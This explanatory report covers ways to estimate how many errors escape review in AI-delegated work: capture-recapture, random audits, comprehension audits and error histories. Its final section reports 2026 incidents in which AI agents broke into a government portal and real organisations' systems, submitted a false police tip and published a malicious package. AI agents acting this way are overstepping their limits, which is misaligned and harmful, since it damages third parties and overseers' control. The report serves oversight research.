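Researchers tested capture-recapture on software inspections, in which several people separately look for defects in the same document or code. It tended to underestimate the number of defects. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that software doesn't fully meet. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared several versions of the method using data from actual inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial.

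The main problem is that some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose a document contains 20 easy errors, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 20 errors, and about 16 of these are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 24, almost exactly the number they found between them. The reviewers would conclude that they had missed at most one error, when they had missed about 16.

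Some versions of capture-recapture allow for this. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them into four types, depending on whether they assume that errors differ in difficulty and whether reviewers differ in skill. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations recommended Mh-JK, which assumes that errors differ in difficulty but reviewers are equally skilled. With two reviewers, its simplest form adds half the errors that only one reviewer found to the total number found. This would raise the estimate in the example from 24 to 27, still far below the true total of 40.

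Organisations can also try to correct the estimate using past inspections, but the evidence is mixed. *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections* (Runeson and Wohlin, 1998) found that a correction based on experience gave significantly better estimates. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried adjusting the models by their errors on earlier inspections, and found theoretical limits to the approach that the data confirmed. A correction based on past inspections may also fail when a new AI model makes different errors.

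Ahrefors and colleagues also concluded that the method needed more use in practice. The method's estimates are probably best treated as minimums. If two reviewers' lists barely overlap, many errors almost certainly remain, but a large overlap is much weaker evidence that few remain.

### When both reviewers use the same AI assistant

Underestimation is likely to be worst when two reviewers share a blind spot. If the document in the first example contained another 10 errors that neither A nor B could recognise, their lists would not change and the formula would still give 20. Using the same AI assistant can create blind spots that the reviewers wouldn't otherwise have. Both will tend to find the errors it flags and overlook the others, so their lists overlap more and the estimate of missed errors falls.

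*Augmentation or erosion?* shows how strongly AI suggestions can influence reviewers. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%. If two very experienced radiologists saw the same suggestion and their errors were otherwise independent, both would be wrong about 30% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 3% when it was right. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good system's would be, so the results show how wrong suggestions affect reviewers, not how often they cause harm in practice.

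Repeating an AI review doesn't solve the problem either. In one test in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, a function used the wrong method of interpolation (estimating values between known points). All five runs of the AI review raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the function correct. Anyone who counted these as five independent reviews would have been very confident in faulty code. Detection varied between models from different companies, so a mixed panel would probably catch some bugs that a single model misses.

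An organisation can reduce the overlap by having at least one reviewer work without AI, or by having both reviewers record their findings before they see the assistant's. This won't make people and AI fully independent. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence from breast screening that lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. It proposes checking whether clinicians and AI make mistakes on the same cases, which is possible only where experts can establish the right answer.

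Planted errors can show whether two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so the two methods work better together. If each reviewer misses 30% of 40 planted errors, and their misses are independent, they should have only three or four misses in common. If they have ten in common, they share a blind spot, and a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of errors based on their reviews will be too low. This test can detect shared blind spots only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

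## Random deep audits of work that passed routine review

To measure directly how many real mistakes remain in accepted work, an organisation has to re-examine some of it in a deep audit, giving experts more time, better tools and fuller records than the first reviewers had. Planted errors and double review do not measure this directly. If the organisation picks the outputs to audit at random, the share found faulty is an unbiased estimate of the faulty share of all its accepted work. This means the estimate would be right on average over many samples, although any single audit can be some way off.

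Targeted checks, unlike random ones, don't give a reliable estimate of the overall fault rate. Suppose 3% of a team's accepted work is faulty, and auditors pick the 200 outputs that look riskiest. If they found faults in 30 of them (15%) and applied that rate to all accepted work, they would overstate the problem fivefold. Checks that start from user complaints usually understate it, because they miss faults that no user has noticed. Targeting is still the better way to find faults to fix, since 200 random audits would find only about six. An organisation can do both if it reports the results separately.

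### From a sample to an estimate

Suppose the team accepted 10,000 outputs in a year, and auditors find faults in 6 of 200 chosen at random:

escaped errors ≈ 10,000 × 6 / 200 = 300

Because it is based on only six faults, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 140 to 640. Halving its width would take about four times as many audits.

The estimated fault rate would be just as precise if the team had accepted 10 million outputs, because precision depends almost entirely on how many outputs the auditors examine. At that volume, the same 3% would mean 300,000 faulty outputs instead of 300. Routine review has to grow with the volume of AI work to keep the same coverage, but a random audit can stay the same size and still give a usable fault rate.

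The escape rate is the share of all errors that routine review missed. If reviewers caught 200 errors in the same year and missed an estimated 300, the team's agents made about 500 in total and 60% escaped. Because the audit only estimates the number missed, the true escape rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 76%.

Auditors also make mistakes. If they catch only 80% of the faults in the outputs they examine, the six they found imply 7.5 in the sample and 375 in all the accepted work. False alarms push the estimate the other way, and they matter a lot when faults are rare. If auditors wrongly condemn 1% of sound outputs, about two of the six "faults" are not faults at all. Both corrections fit in one formula:

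fault rate ≈ (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If auditors flag 3% of the outputs they check, catch 80% of faulty ones and wrongly flag 1% of sound ones, the fault rate is 2.5% and about 250 errors escaped. The organisation can measure the auditors' detection and false-alarm rates by mixing outputs already known to be faulty or sound into their caseload.

Some faults matter far more than others, and a simple random sample may contain few of the outputs where a fault would do most harm. A stratified sample divides the work into groups, or strata, and draws at random within each one. The team might audit changes to payment and security code more heavily than the rest:

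| Stratum | Outputs accepted | Outputs audited | Faults found | Estimated faulty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 1,000 | 100 | 4 | 40 |
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 100 | 3 | 270 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **200** | **7** | **310** |

Each fault found in the high-stakes group stands for 10 outputs, and each fault in the ordinary group stands for 90. Ignoring these weights and scaling up 7 faults out of 200 would give an estimate of 350. A simple random sample of 200 would have included only about 20 high-stakes outputs, and if 4% of those were faulty, auditors would have a 44% chance of finding no faults among them. Auditing more high-stakes outputs makes the estimate for ordinary work less precise, because it comes from 100 audits instead of about 180.

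### How many audits it takes to find one fault

An organisation may only want to know whether a problem exists at all. If a share f of the work is faulty, a randomly chosen output is sound with probability 1 − f, and n of them are all sound with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance P of finding at least one fault is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, which rearranges to:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f), rounded up

| Fault rate (f) | 50% chance of finding one | 90% | 95% | 99% |
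|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Bodkin and colleagues publish the sample sizes for fault rates of 5%, 10% and 25% at 50%, 90% and 99%, and the formula reproduces all nine.

In the last row, one output in 1,000 contains a disastrous fault, and the organisation needs about 3,000 audits for a 95% chance of seeing even one example. (The formula assumes a very large volume of work. With only 10,000 outputs, about 2,600 audits would be enough, but that is still about a quarter of the total.) At two hours each, 3,000 audits would occupy three or four people for a year, and a slow expert re-examination can take much longer. If an audit of 200 outputs finds no faults, that is good evidence against widespread carelessness, but an audit of that size would miss a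 fault this rare 82% of the time. When one mistake could be catastrophic, sampling can't replace checking every output.

### Medicare claims, tax returns and ballots

Public agencies have used random audits on a large scale for years. One of the biggest programmes covers Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the scheme, estimates each year how much of Medicare's payments is improper. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, defines improper payments as those that break Medicare's policies or have too little information to tell whether they do.

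Reviewers request the medical records behind a random sample of claims and decide whether Medicare should have paid them. CMS divides most types of claim into about 100 strata by kind of service, and adds strata in some high-spending services for providers who are more likely to bill wrongly (*2025 Medicare Fee-for-Service Supplemental Improper Payment Data*, 2025). The 2025 estimate for traditional Medicare used 37,651 claims worth $282 million, less than a tenth of a percent of the $440 billion the programme spent. Even so, CMS's *Improper Payment Rates and Additional Data* puts improper payments at 6.55% of spending, with a fairly narrow 95% interval of 5.9% to 7.2%. The rate was 12.09% in 2015.

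The weights make a large difference. About 17% of the sampled Part B lines (individual billed items, such as doctors' services and tests) contained an error. CMS's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* estimates that 8.44% of Part B money was paid improperly. The first figure is higher partly because the sample deliberately includes a larger share of risky claims, and partly because the figure counts lines instead of dollars.

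Comparing reviewed work with unreviewed work in the same data can give the false impression that review makes claims worse. Among claims for medical equipment and supplies, 79 sampled lines had already gone through what CMS calls routine review, and 32 of them (41%) contained errors, compared with 22% of the 15,503 lines with no earlier review. This is probably because Medicare's contractors pick suspicious claims to review. The group of 79 lines is also small.

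CMS warns that the claims its reviewers passed could still contain fraud and other problems they didn't recognise. For example, a provider's convincingly forged records would look fine. Some payments counted as improper may also have been correct. According to CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026), most improper payments across its programmes were cases where the paperwork was too thin for a reviewer to decide. The improper payment rate therefore measures departures from the rules, including record-keeping rules, and CMS stresses that it does not measure fraud. Anyone running a deep audit of AI work would also have to decide whether to count an undocumented but possibly correct output as a fault.

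The accounting firm Ernst & Young assessed the sampling method for traditional Medicare on behalf of the health department's inspector general, and found that the programme complied with every reporting requirement that applied to it (HHS OIG, *Department of Health and Human Services Met Many Requirements*, 2026). The audits' main weakness as a warning system is that they are slow. The 2025 figure, published in January 2026, covers claims submitted between July 2023 and June 2024. A company whose AI agents change every few months would need results much sooner.

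The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has gone further in correcting for what its auditors miss. It audits a random sample of individual tax returns through its National Research Program, then adjusts the results using detection controlled estimation. If some examiners regularly find more unreported income than others on similar returns, this statistical method uses the difference to estimate how much the others overlooked.

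The correction raised the estimate of tax that individuals underreported in 2014–2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. By this estimate, trained examiners conducting research audits found only about 52% of the underreported tax. GAO criticised the IRS for not analysing why its examiners missed so much. Such an analysis would make the adjustment more reliable and might help examiners miss less. The technique also can't fully account for evasion that no examiner would recognise, because it is based on what the better examiners find.

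The IRS (2023) gives no standard errors for its projections because it combines several methods and then projects the results into later years, which makes the uncertainty hard to state. According to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, the latest projection, a $696 billion gap between tax owed and tax paid on time for 2022, still draws on audits of 2014–2016 returns, adjusted to 2022 filing patterns. The update due in autumn 2025 is late. Johnson, who set up a research programme at the IRS, also reports that the agency's chief executive has questioned how useful the estimates are. Even a random audit programme that has produced sound statistics for decades can depend on the support of current management.

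Election officials use random audits to answer the narrower question of whether the announced winner really won. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw ballots at random and compare each paper ballot with the machine's record of it. They stop when the evidence is strong enough that a wrong result would have had only a small chance, say 5%, of passing the audit. Otherwise they keep drawing, up to a full hand count. Colorado ran the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017.

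Misreading one ballot can change the margin between two candidates by at most two votes, so if the announced winner leads by 2% of the ballots, a wrong result requires errors on at least 1% of them. If errors were that common, the formula above gives a chance below 5% that about 300 randomly chosen ballots would all match their records. Checking a 10% lead takes about 60 ballots, and checking a 0.2% lead takes about 3,000. Officials need to check more if they find any mismatches. In 2020 the presidential race in Georgia was so close that the state counted all of its roughly five million ballots by hand, which confirmed the winner.

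Officials decide in advance what size of error would matter and how much risk of missing it they will accept, and they commit to a full count if the sample is inconclusive. An organisation auditing AI work could do the same, for example by agreeing to re-review a whole month's output if too many sampled items are faulty.

### Auditing whether people understand the work

A fault audit estimates how much accepted work is wrong, but it doesn't show whether anyone at the organisation understood the work when they accepted it. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would test this, but nobody has run one yet.

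Each comprehension audit covers one contribution, meaning a piece of research or engineering that changes the organisation's products or beliefs. This could be a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. A single contribution may include hundreds of pull requests or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did.

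Auditors have a limited budget. They can select a contribution because it is important or new, because it seems to have had little review activity, or at random. After studying a contribution, they can drop it if the evidence of understanding looks good, but they must write down their reasons. They may not drop contributions selected at random, because the sample would then no longer be random and could not show what share of the company's work its staff understand.

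The auditors read the code, the experimental results and the development history before telling the team about the audit. They may use AI to prepare, but they have to understand the work well enough to hold the conversation themselves. The meeting takes place soon after the team is told, so that nobody has time to cram. It works like a thesis defence, lasts perhaps ninety minutes, and covers what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, how it fails and how it changed. Team members may use software, including AI, to find and display their work but not to analyse it or compose answers. They have to say when an answer reflects something they learned after approving the work, because the audit concerns what they understood when they approved it.

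At least one person in the team must thoroughly understand the design, the behaviour of the code and the process the team followed. Good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results is enough. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does beyond what the field knows.

| Grade | Grounds | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | For each aspect, at least one team member can answer adequately | Optional recommendations |
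| Conditional pass | A gap in a non-critical area, or knowledge lost when someone left | The responsible manager closes the gap by a deadline, and auditors check |
| Failure | A significant gap in something important, or a pattern of gaps | The company pauses the work and any release that depends on it until auditors verify the remedy |
| Unable to assess | The meeting did not take place in the allowed time | The same restrictions as for a failure, until it does |

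After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to roll back affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal unless the board changes them. People who build on the work of a colleague who has left have to rebuild an understanding of it, within about two months for an important system.

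The proposal comes with two invented cases that show how the grades should work. In one, the team answers questions about the overall design well but fails when an auditor follows up. In the other, a team passes despite taking a shortcut under deadline pressure, because its members understand the whole system, including the part they put off.

### The pilot plan

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits at a leading AI company, enough for a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. Two outside auditors would work full-time for roughly three months, spending about two weeks learning the company's systems and then conducting about two audits a week. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that this would take the auditors about 1,000 hours, or 45 hours per audit, and the company's staff 150 hours, mostly in 22 ninety-minute meetings with four people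 in each. Failures in the pilot would have no binding consequences.

Because outright failures may be rare, the pilot would also count smaller gaps in understanding. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if auditors find few gaps, the pilot can't show whether the staff understand their work well or the audit is bad at detecting ignorance. Even if all 22 contributions passed, the true failure rate could be as high as 13%. A company could improve the test by including a few teams that had agreed in advance to accept an agent's work without reading it. If those teams also passed, that would suggest the audit doesn't reliably detect ignorance.

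One of the success criteria also looks too easy to meet. The pilot requires the auditors, grading separately, to agree on at least 90% of their ratings of individual topics. But two auditors who each marked down 5% of topics at random would agree 90.5% of the time. The pilot should also report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

### Objections to comprehension audits

The standard requires different levels of understanding, which is a reasonably good answer to critics who might call it impossible because nobody fully understands modern AI models. Engineers have always had to know what they built and why, even when they couldn't explain everything the trained model did. Other industries examine people in a similar way. Bodkin and colleagues mention the licensing of nuclear operators and pilots, but note that those people operate systems whose principles are well understood.

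Cramming is harder to prevent. Short notice, unscripted follow-up questions, a ban on AI-written answers and the rule against disciplining anyone for a poor result would all help. But a paused release could cost a company a great deal, and colleagues will know whose answers caused the pause, so people will still feel pressure to rehearse. It would be a benefit if the prospect of an audit led people to study their agents' work as they went along. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

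Auditors' independence may be the weakest part of the scheme. An outside auditor that depends on one of a handful of AI companies for revenue or continued access has reasons to avoid failing that company. Proposed remedies include mandatory audits by firms the company doesn't choose, and a board or regulator that oversees the auditors. But few firms have the necessary expertise, and most of them rely on the companies' voluntary cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, though neither commitment includes testing what their staff understand.

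Some researchers would dispute that people need to understand the work at all, and would rather have AI systems check each other. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate for this, so human understanding should remain a requirement until someone does. This is a reasonable default for work on the most powerful systems, where mistakes could spread into later models, but it is less persuasive for ordinary software. Bodkin and colleagues themselves recommend starting with the leading AI companies, partly because expert auditors are scarce.

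A comprehension audit also won't catch everything a fault audit would. The grading rules don't count errors of scientific judgement as failures of understanding, so a team that can clearly explain a wrong conclusion could pass. A team can also fail because it doesn't understand code that works. Companies would need both kinds of audit to know how much of their work is wrong and how much of it they understand.

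### When auditors can't judge the work either

All of these estimates depend on an expert with enough time being able to tell good work from bad. For some AI output, such as a long analysis with thousands of intermediate steps, experts won't be able to. If auditors have to choose between "faulty" and "sound", they will probably mark most of the work they can't follow as sound, and the estimated fault rate will fall as the work becomes harder to judge.

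A better audit would allow "can't tell" as a verdict. US law similarly requires agencies to report "unknown payments", which they can't classify as proper or improper because the documents are missing or inadequate. Suppose that among the 200 audited outputs, 6 are faulty, 14 are impossible to judge and 180 are sound. The fault rate in the sample is then between 3% and 10%, which would mean 300 to 1,000 faulty outputs among the 10,000. If the share of outputs that are impossible to judge grows from one audit to the next, people are losing the ability to check the work, even if the number of confirmed faults stays the same.

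Auditors may be able to resolve some of those cases with more effort. They can ask for better records, rerun an experiment from scratch or bring in a second specialist. They can also use AI tools to find their way through the material, preferably a different model from the one the original reviewers used.

The IRS uses a statistical correction for differences in auditors' skill, but the correction works only if at least some examiners recognise the problem. Ballot audits avoid this difficulty because the paper record is independent of the machine and anyone can read it. Some delegated work can be checked in a similar way. For example, a second program can repeat a calculation by a different method. For much of the rest, a fault that no auditor can recognise may be discovered only when something that depends on the work breaks.

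## Records of how long errors go unnoticed

People discover many faults only after the work is in use, when a program crashes, a customer complains or a colleague rereads an old analysis. An organisation that records each discovery builds an error history and can use it to estimate detection lag and escape rate without planting errors or paying for audits. The history takes little work to keep, but it is easy to misread because it leaves out every fault that nobody has found yet.

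### What an error history needs

Calculating detection lag requires the date each fault entered the work and the date someone found it. The records should also show who found the fault, because a fault staff find in a scheduled check reflects better on oversight than one a customer finds. They should include severity too, so that a thousand spelling mistakes don't hide one lost payment. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies keep such records, sorted by how closely people had reviewed the work.

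The date an error was introduced is usually the hardest to establish. Software researchers often estimate it with an algorithm called SZZ, which starts from a bug fix and traces the corrected lines back to the change that introduced them. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) collects evidence of problems with these estimates. Using a different method to compare two versions of a file changes SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of bug fixes. Many of the lines SZZ flags come from harmless reorganisation of the code, and about a third of bug reports are mislabelled.

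Which dates to measure between also depends on the question. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of flaws in encryption software, separates the time a flaw sits in the code from the time an attacker could use it. The second period runs from the flaw's release until users install the fix. Suppose a programmer writes a flaw in January, the company releases it in March, someone finds it in June and a customer installs the fix in September. The detection lag is five months, from January to June, while the customer is exposed for six months, from March to September.

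Published dates can also be wrong. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found that some fixed versions of software came out before the flaw's recorded disclosure date, which made it hard to calculate how long the fixes took.

### An escape rate based on the errors found so far

Calculating the true escape rate would require a list of all errors, including those nobody has found. An organisation working from its error history usually calculates this instead:

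reported escape rate = errors found after acceptance / (errors found in review + errors found after acceptance)

Suppose reviewers catch 100 errors in a quarter's work and miss another 100, so the true escape rate is 50%. Users and staff then find half of the remaining errors each quarter. At the end of the first quarter they have found 50, and the reported escape rate is 50 out of 150, or 33%. After a year they have found 94, and the reported rate for the same work has risen to 48%.

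If people check accepted work less carefully and find only 25% of the remaining errors each quarter, the first reported rate is 25 out of 125, or 20%. The reported rate has improved from 33%, even though reviewers caught and missed as many errors as before.

### Why the newest quarter looks best

The same thing happens to simple counts of faults. If 100 faults enter use each quarter, this is how many people will have found as the work ages:

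| Time since the quarter began | Half of the remaining faults found each quarter | A quarter of the remaining faults found each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50 | 25 |
| 6 months | 75 | 44 |
| 9 months | 88 | 58 |
| 12 months | 94 | 68 |

Recent work looks better than old work even when checking is steady. At the end of a year in the "half" column, a chart of known faults by the quarter in which they entered would show 94, 88, 75 and 50. The AI would seem to be improving fast, although each quarter's work contained 100 faults.

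If checking then weakens to the "quarter" rate, the chart at the end of the fifth quarter shows 95, 91, 81, 63 and 25. A manager could conclude that the AI now makes about a quarter as many mistakes as it did a year earlier. The newest number is low partly because people have had less time to find that quarter's errors and partly because they are checking less well.

Counting faults by the date they were discovered removes the effect of age but misleads in another way. Suppose people make 100 faults a quarter, and checking has long found half of the remaining faults each quarter. The organisation then finds 100 faults a quarter, and another 100 are still hidden at the end of each one. If checking weakens and finds only 25% of the remaining faults each quarter, the number found drops to 50, which looks like an improvement. It then climbs through 63, 72 and 79 back towards 100, which looks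 like a return to normal, but by then about 300 faults are hidden. In the long run, the number found depends on how many faults people make, while the strength of checking determines how many are hidden at any one time.

### Comparing work of the same age

The simplest correction is to compare each quarter's work at the same age. In the example, the counts three months after the start of each quarter are 50, 50, 50, 50 and 25. This removes the false improvement over the first four quarters but not the drop in the fifth. The newest work alone can't show whether the AI is making half as many mistakes or people are finding half as large a share of them.

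Older work can help to settle this. If the AI has improved, people should go on finding faults in last year's work at the usual pace. If checking has weakened, discoveries in old work should fall too. The table shows how many faults people would find during the fifth quarter, by when the work entered use:

| Work from | No change | New work has half as many faults | Checking is half as effective |
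|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth quarter | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Fourth quarter | 25 | 25 | 13 |
| Third quarter | 13 | 13 | 6 |
| Second quarter | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| First quarter | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The organisation could therefore notice the weakening in the first quarter it happens. But the comparison needs a fair number of faults. A team with 10 faults a quarter instead of 100 would be comparing about five discoveries in old work with about two, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison is also reliable only if people's attention to old and new work changes together. If a large increase in new work draws staff away from the old, discoveries in old work will fall even though checking of new work is as good as ever. A better tool for finding faults would increase discoveries in old work and make that work look suddenly worse.

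### Corrections from epidemiology

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with disease counts. In the 1980s, reports of AIDS cases often reached health agencies months after the diagnosis, so the most recent months always seemed to have fewer cases. Statisticians used older cases to estimate what share of reports arrives within a given time, then scaled up the recent counts:

estimated total = number found so far / share usually found by this age

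This correction works well when checking is steady. The 50 faults found in the newest quarter become 50 / 0.5 = 100, and the 75 found in the quarter before become 75 / 0.75 = 100. But if checking has weakened and the organisation has found only 25 faults in the newest quarter, the old pattern gives 25 / 0.5 = 50, half the true number. The correction assumes that delays haven't changed, but a change in delays is what the organisation is trying to detect.

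It can estimate the new pattern by waiting another quarter. Under weak checking, people find 25 faults in the first quarter and about 19 in the second. Each quarter's discoveries are about three-quarters of the last, and a series that starts at 25 and shrinks by a quarter each time adds up to 100. In general:

total ≈ (found in first quarter)² / (found in first quarter − found in second quarter)

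This estimate is very sensitive to chance. If people had found 22 faults in the second quarter instead of 19, the estimate would be about 208, and with 15 it would be about 63. It also assumes that every remaining fault is equally easy to find, which is unlikely. *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks* (2018) examined how often programmers had revised more than a billion lines of open-source code, and treated each revision as a chance to notice a hidden flaw. For several programs, the chance of discovery was 20% or less even over many versions. Much of that chance came in the first few versions after a release, and large parts of the code then went unedited.

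If nobody looks at half of the work, the formula estimates only the faults in the other half. In the example, people would find 25 faults and then 12 or 13, and the estimate would be about 50 instead of 100. Random audits avoid this problem because they include work that nobody would otherwise revisit. They can also shorten the lag.

### Survival curves

A survival curve shows what share of errors is still undiscovered at each age. The usual method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, counts each error for as long as it has been observed. Suppose an organisation plants 40 errors, so it knows the total, and people find 10 in their first quarter, leaving 75% undiscovered. Of the other 30, only 20 have been in place long enough to have a second quarter, and people find 5 of those, again leaving 75%. The estimated share still undiscovered after both quarters is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. The ten newest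 errors count only in the first step, so they don't bias the estimate.

A survival curve needs a full list of items, including those nobody has found. An organisation has such a list for planted errors and for faults that an audit uncovers in old work, but not for its real errors in general. A curve based only on discovered faults would always reach zero, because every fault in the data has been found. Researchers can also draw survival curves for lines of code, because they can list every line whether or not it has a fault.

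### How long people's mistakes last

GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), published before coding agents were in use, estimated that a vulnerability in open-source software typically went undetected for 218 weeks, just over four years, and that a fix then took about 4.4 weeks to release. GitHub warned that the first figure was probably too high because its method counted every version a flaw might have affected. Even so, finding a flaw took longer than fixing it. If flaws in agents' code took as long to find, those from 2025 would typically be found in 2029, too late to influence how companies check the agents they use now. Better tools for finding flaws may shorten this delay a lot.

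People usually discover computer intrusions much sooner. In cases the security company Mandiant investigated, the median time attackers spent inside a network before anyone noticed fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024. The 2024 median was 10 days when the victim's own staff noticed, 26 days when an outsider told them and 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom demand. Part of the fall is therefore probably due to the spread of ransomware rather than better defence, which is a good reason to record who discovered each intrusion.

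Flawed scientific papers can go years without being retracted. In 2013 Steen, Casadevall and Fang examined 2,047 retracted papers, mostly in biomedicine, and found that retraction came an average of 33 months after publication. The average was 50 months for papers published up to 2002 and 24 months for later ones. Journals may have become faster at retracting papers, but a paper from 2010 could appear in the data only if its journal had retracted it within about two years. Steen and colleagues acknowledged that some recent papers might have flaws that no one had yet recognised.

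### How long AI-written code lasts

Studies disagree about whether agents' code lasts longer than human code. To find out why, Rahman and colleagues followed 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 projects. They analysed the data in 88 ways, varying, for example, how they traced a line through later edits.

Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to go unmodified for longer than human code. The result for Devin, an agent that works on its own, depended on the method. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code was modified sooner than human code. When they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together, only 3 did, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random.

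These curves are only loosely related to detection lag, because programmers often change a line to add a feature, and a faulty line that nobody touches counts as a survivor. Counting only corrections gives a closer measure. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Xia and Miller of 182 projects, in which programmers replaced agents' code at about the same rate as human code overall but were about 1.5 times as likely, at any given moment, to change it to fix a defect. Agents' code may have more faults, or people may find them sooner. The result also depends on how the researchers separate corrections from other changes. In the data of Rahman and colleagues, sorting by keywords agreed poorly with human judgement (a kappa of 0.38), while language models agreed with it about as well as a second person did (0.69 to 0.72).

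*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked individual problems in AI-written code rather than lines. Of 464,900 problems that AI had introduced, 105,364 (22.7%) were still in the latest version of the software. The problems ranged from an unused variable, which a developer removed after a day, to an undefined variable, which a maintainer fixed after 42 days. The 22.7% combines problems of very different ages and severity. It also doesn't measure how many problems went unnoticed, because developers may know about some of the remaining ones and have decided to leave them.

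*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces bug fixes back to the pull requests that caused the bugs, and reports a decline over time. It suggests that reviewers have become better at handling agents' work and that the agents have improved. Both are plausible, but a decline could also appear because bugs in the latest changes have had the least time to surface. Comparing changes at the same age would show how much of the decline remains.

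### AI incidents in 2026

The delay in telling people about a problem that affects them is separate from the delay in discovering it. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) studies the disclosure delay for software flaws, from the first report to public disclosure. The two delays need different remedies, because slow detection means that nobody is looking in the right place, whereas during a disclosure delay someone already knows about the problem and hasn't passed it on.

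Several recent incidents have dates for both the error and its discovery. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards, which the company had asked to research medical spending, broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents the government released to parliament. The agent got in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after looking back over billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September.

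The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff opened it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised and said it should have handled its response better.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that the company took more than two months to find out. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide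 tip"* (2026) says Anthropic called the police on 7 October. The tip had been in the site's records all along, marked as spam, and had never reached an officer.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations because a test environment that should have been sealed off was connected to the internet. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July. It found the three cases within a day, but an automated search had missed some relevant records. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious.

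| Incident (2026) | Lag to discovery by the developer | Lag from discovery to telling those affected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal, 19 June | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Claude's false police tip, 18 July | More than two months | Less than three weeks |
| Claude's three test incidents, April at the earliest | Up to about 16 weeks | Three days |
| Claude's fourth test incident, January | Six to eight months | Less than six weeks |

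Sometimes someone else stopped the harm long before the developer knew about it. In one of the test incidents, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. PyPI's security system removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July hadn't noticed the intrusions. The cases in Anthropic's October report include submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic called the impact of these cases minimal (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026).

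These cases are too few to establish how long AI misbehaviour usually goes unnoticed. They include only incidents that a company both found and disclosed, so those with the longest lags are missing. Nobody knows how many incidents were never found or disclosed, so we can't calculate an escape rate from these cases either. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will also look worse than one that does neither.

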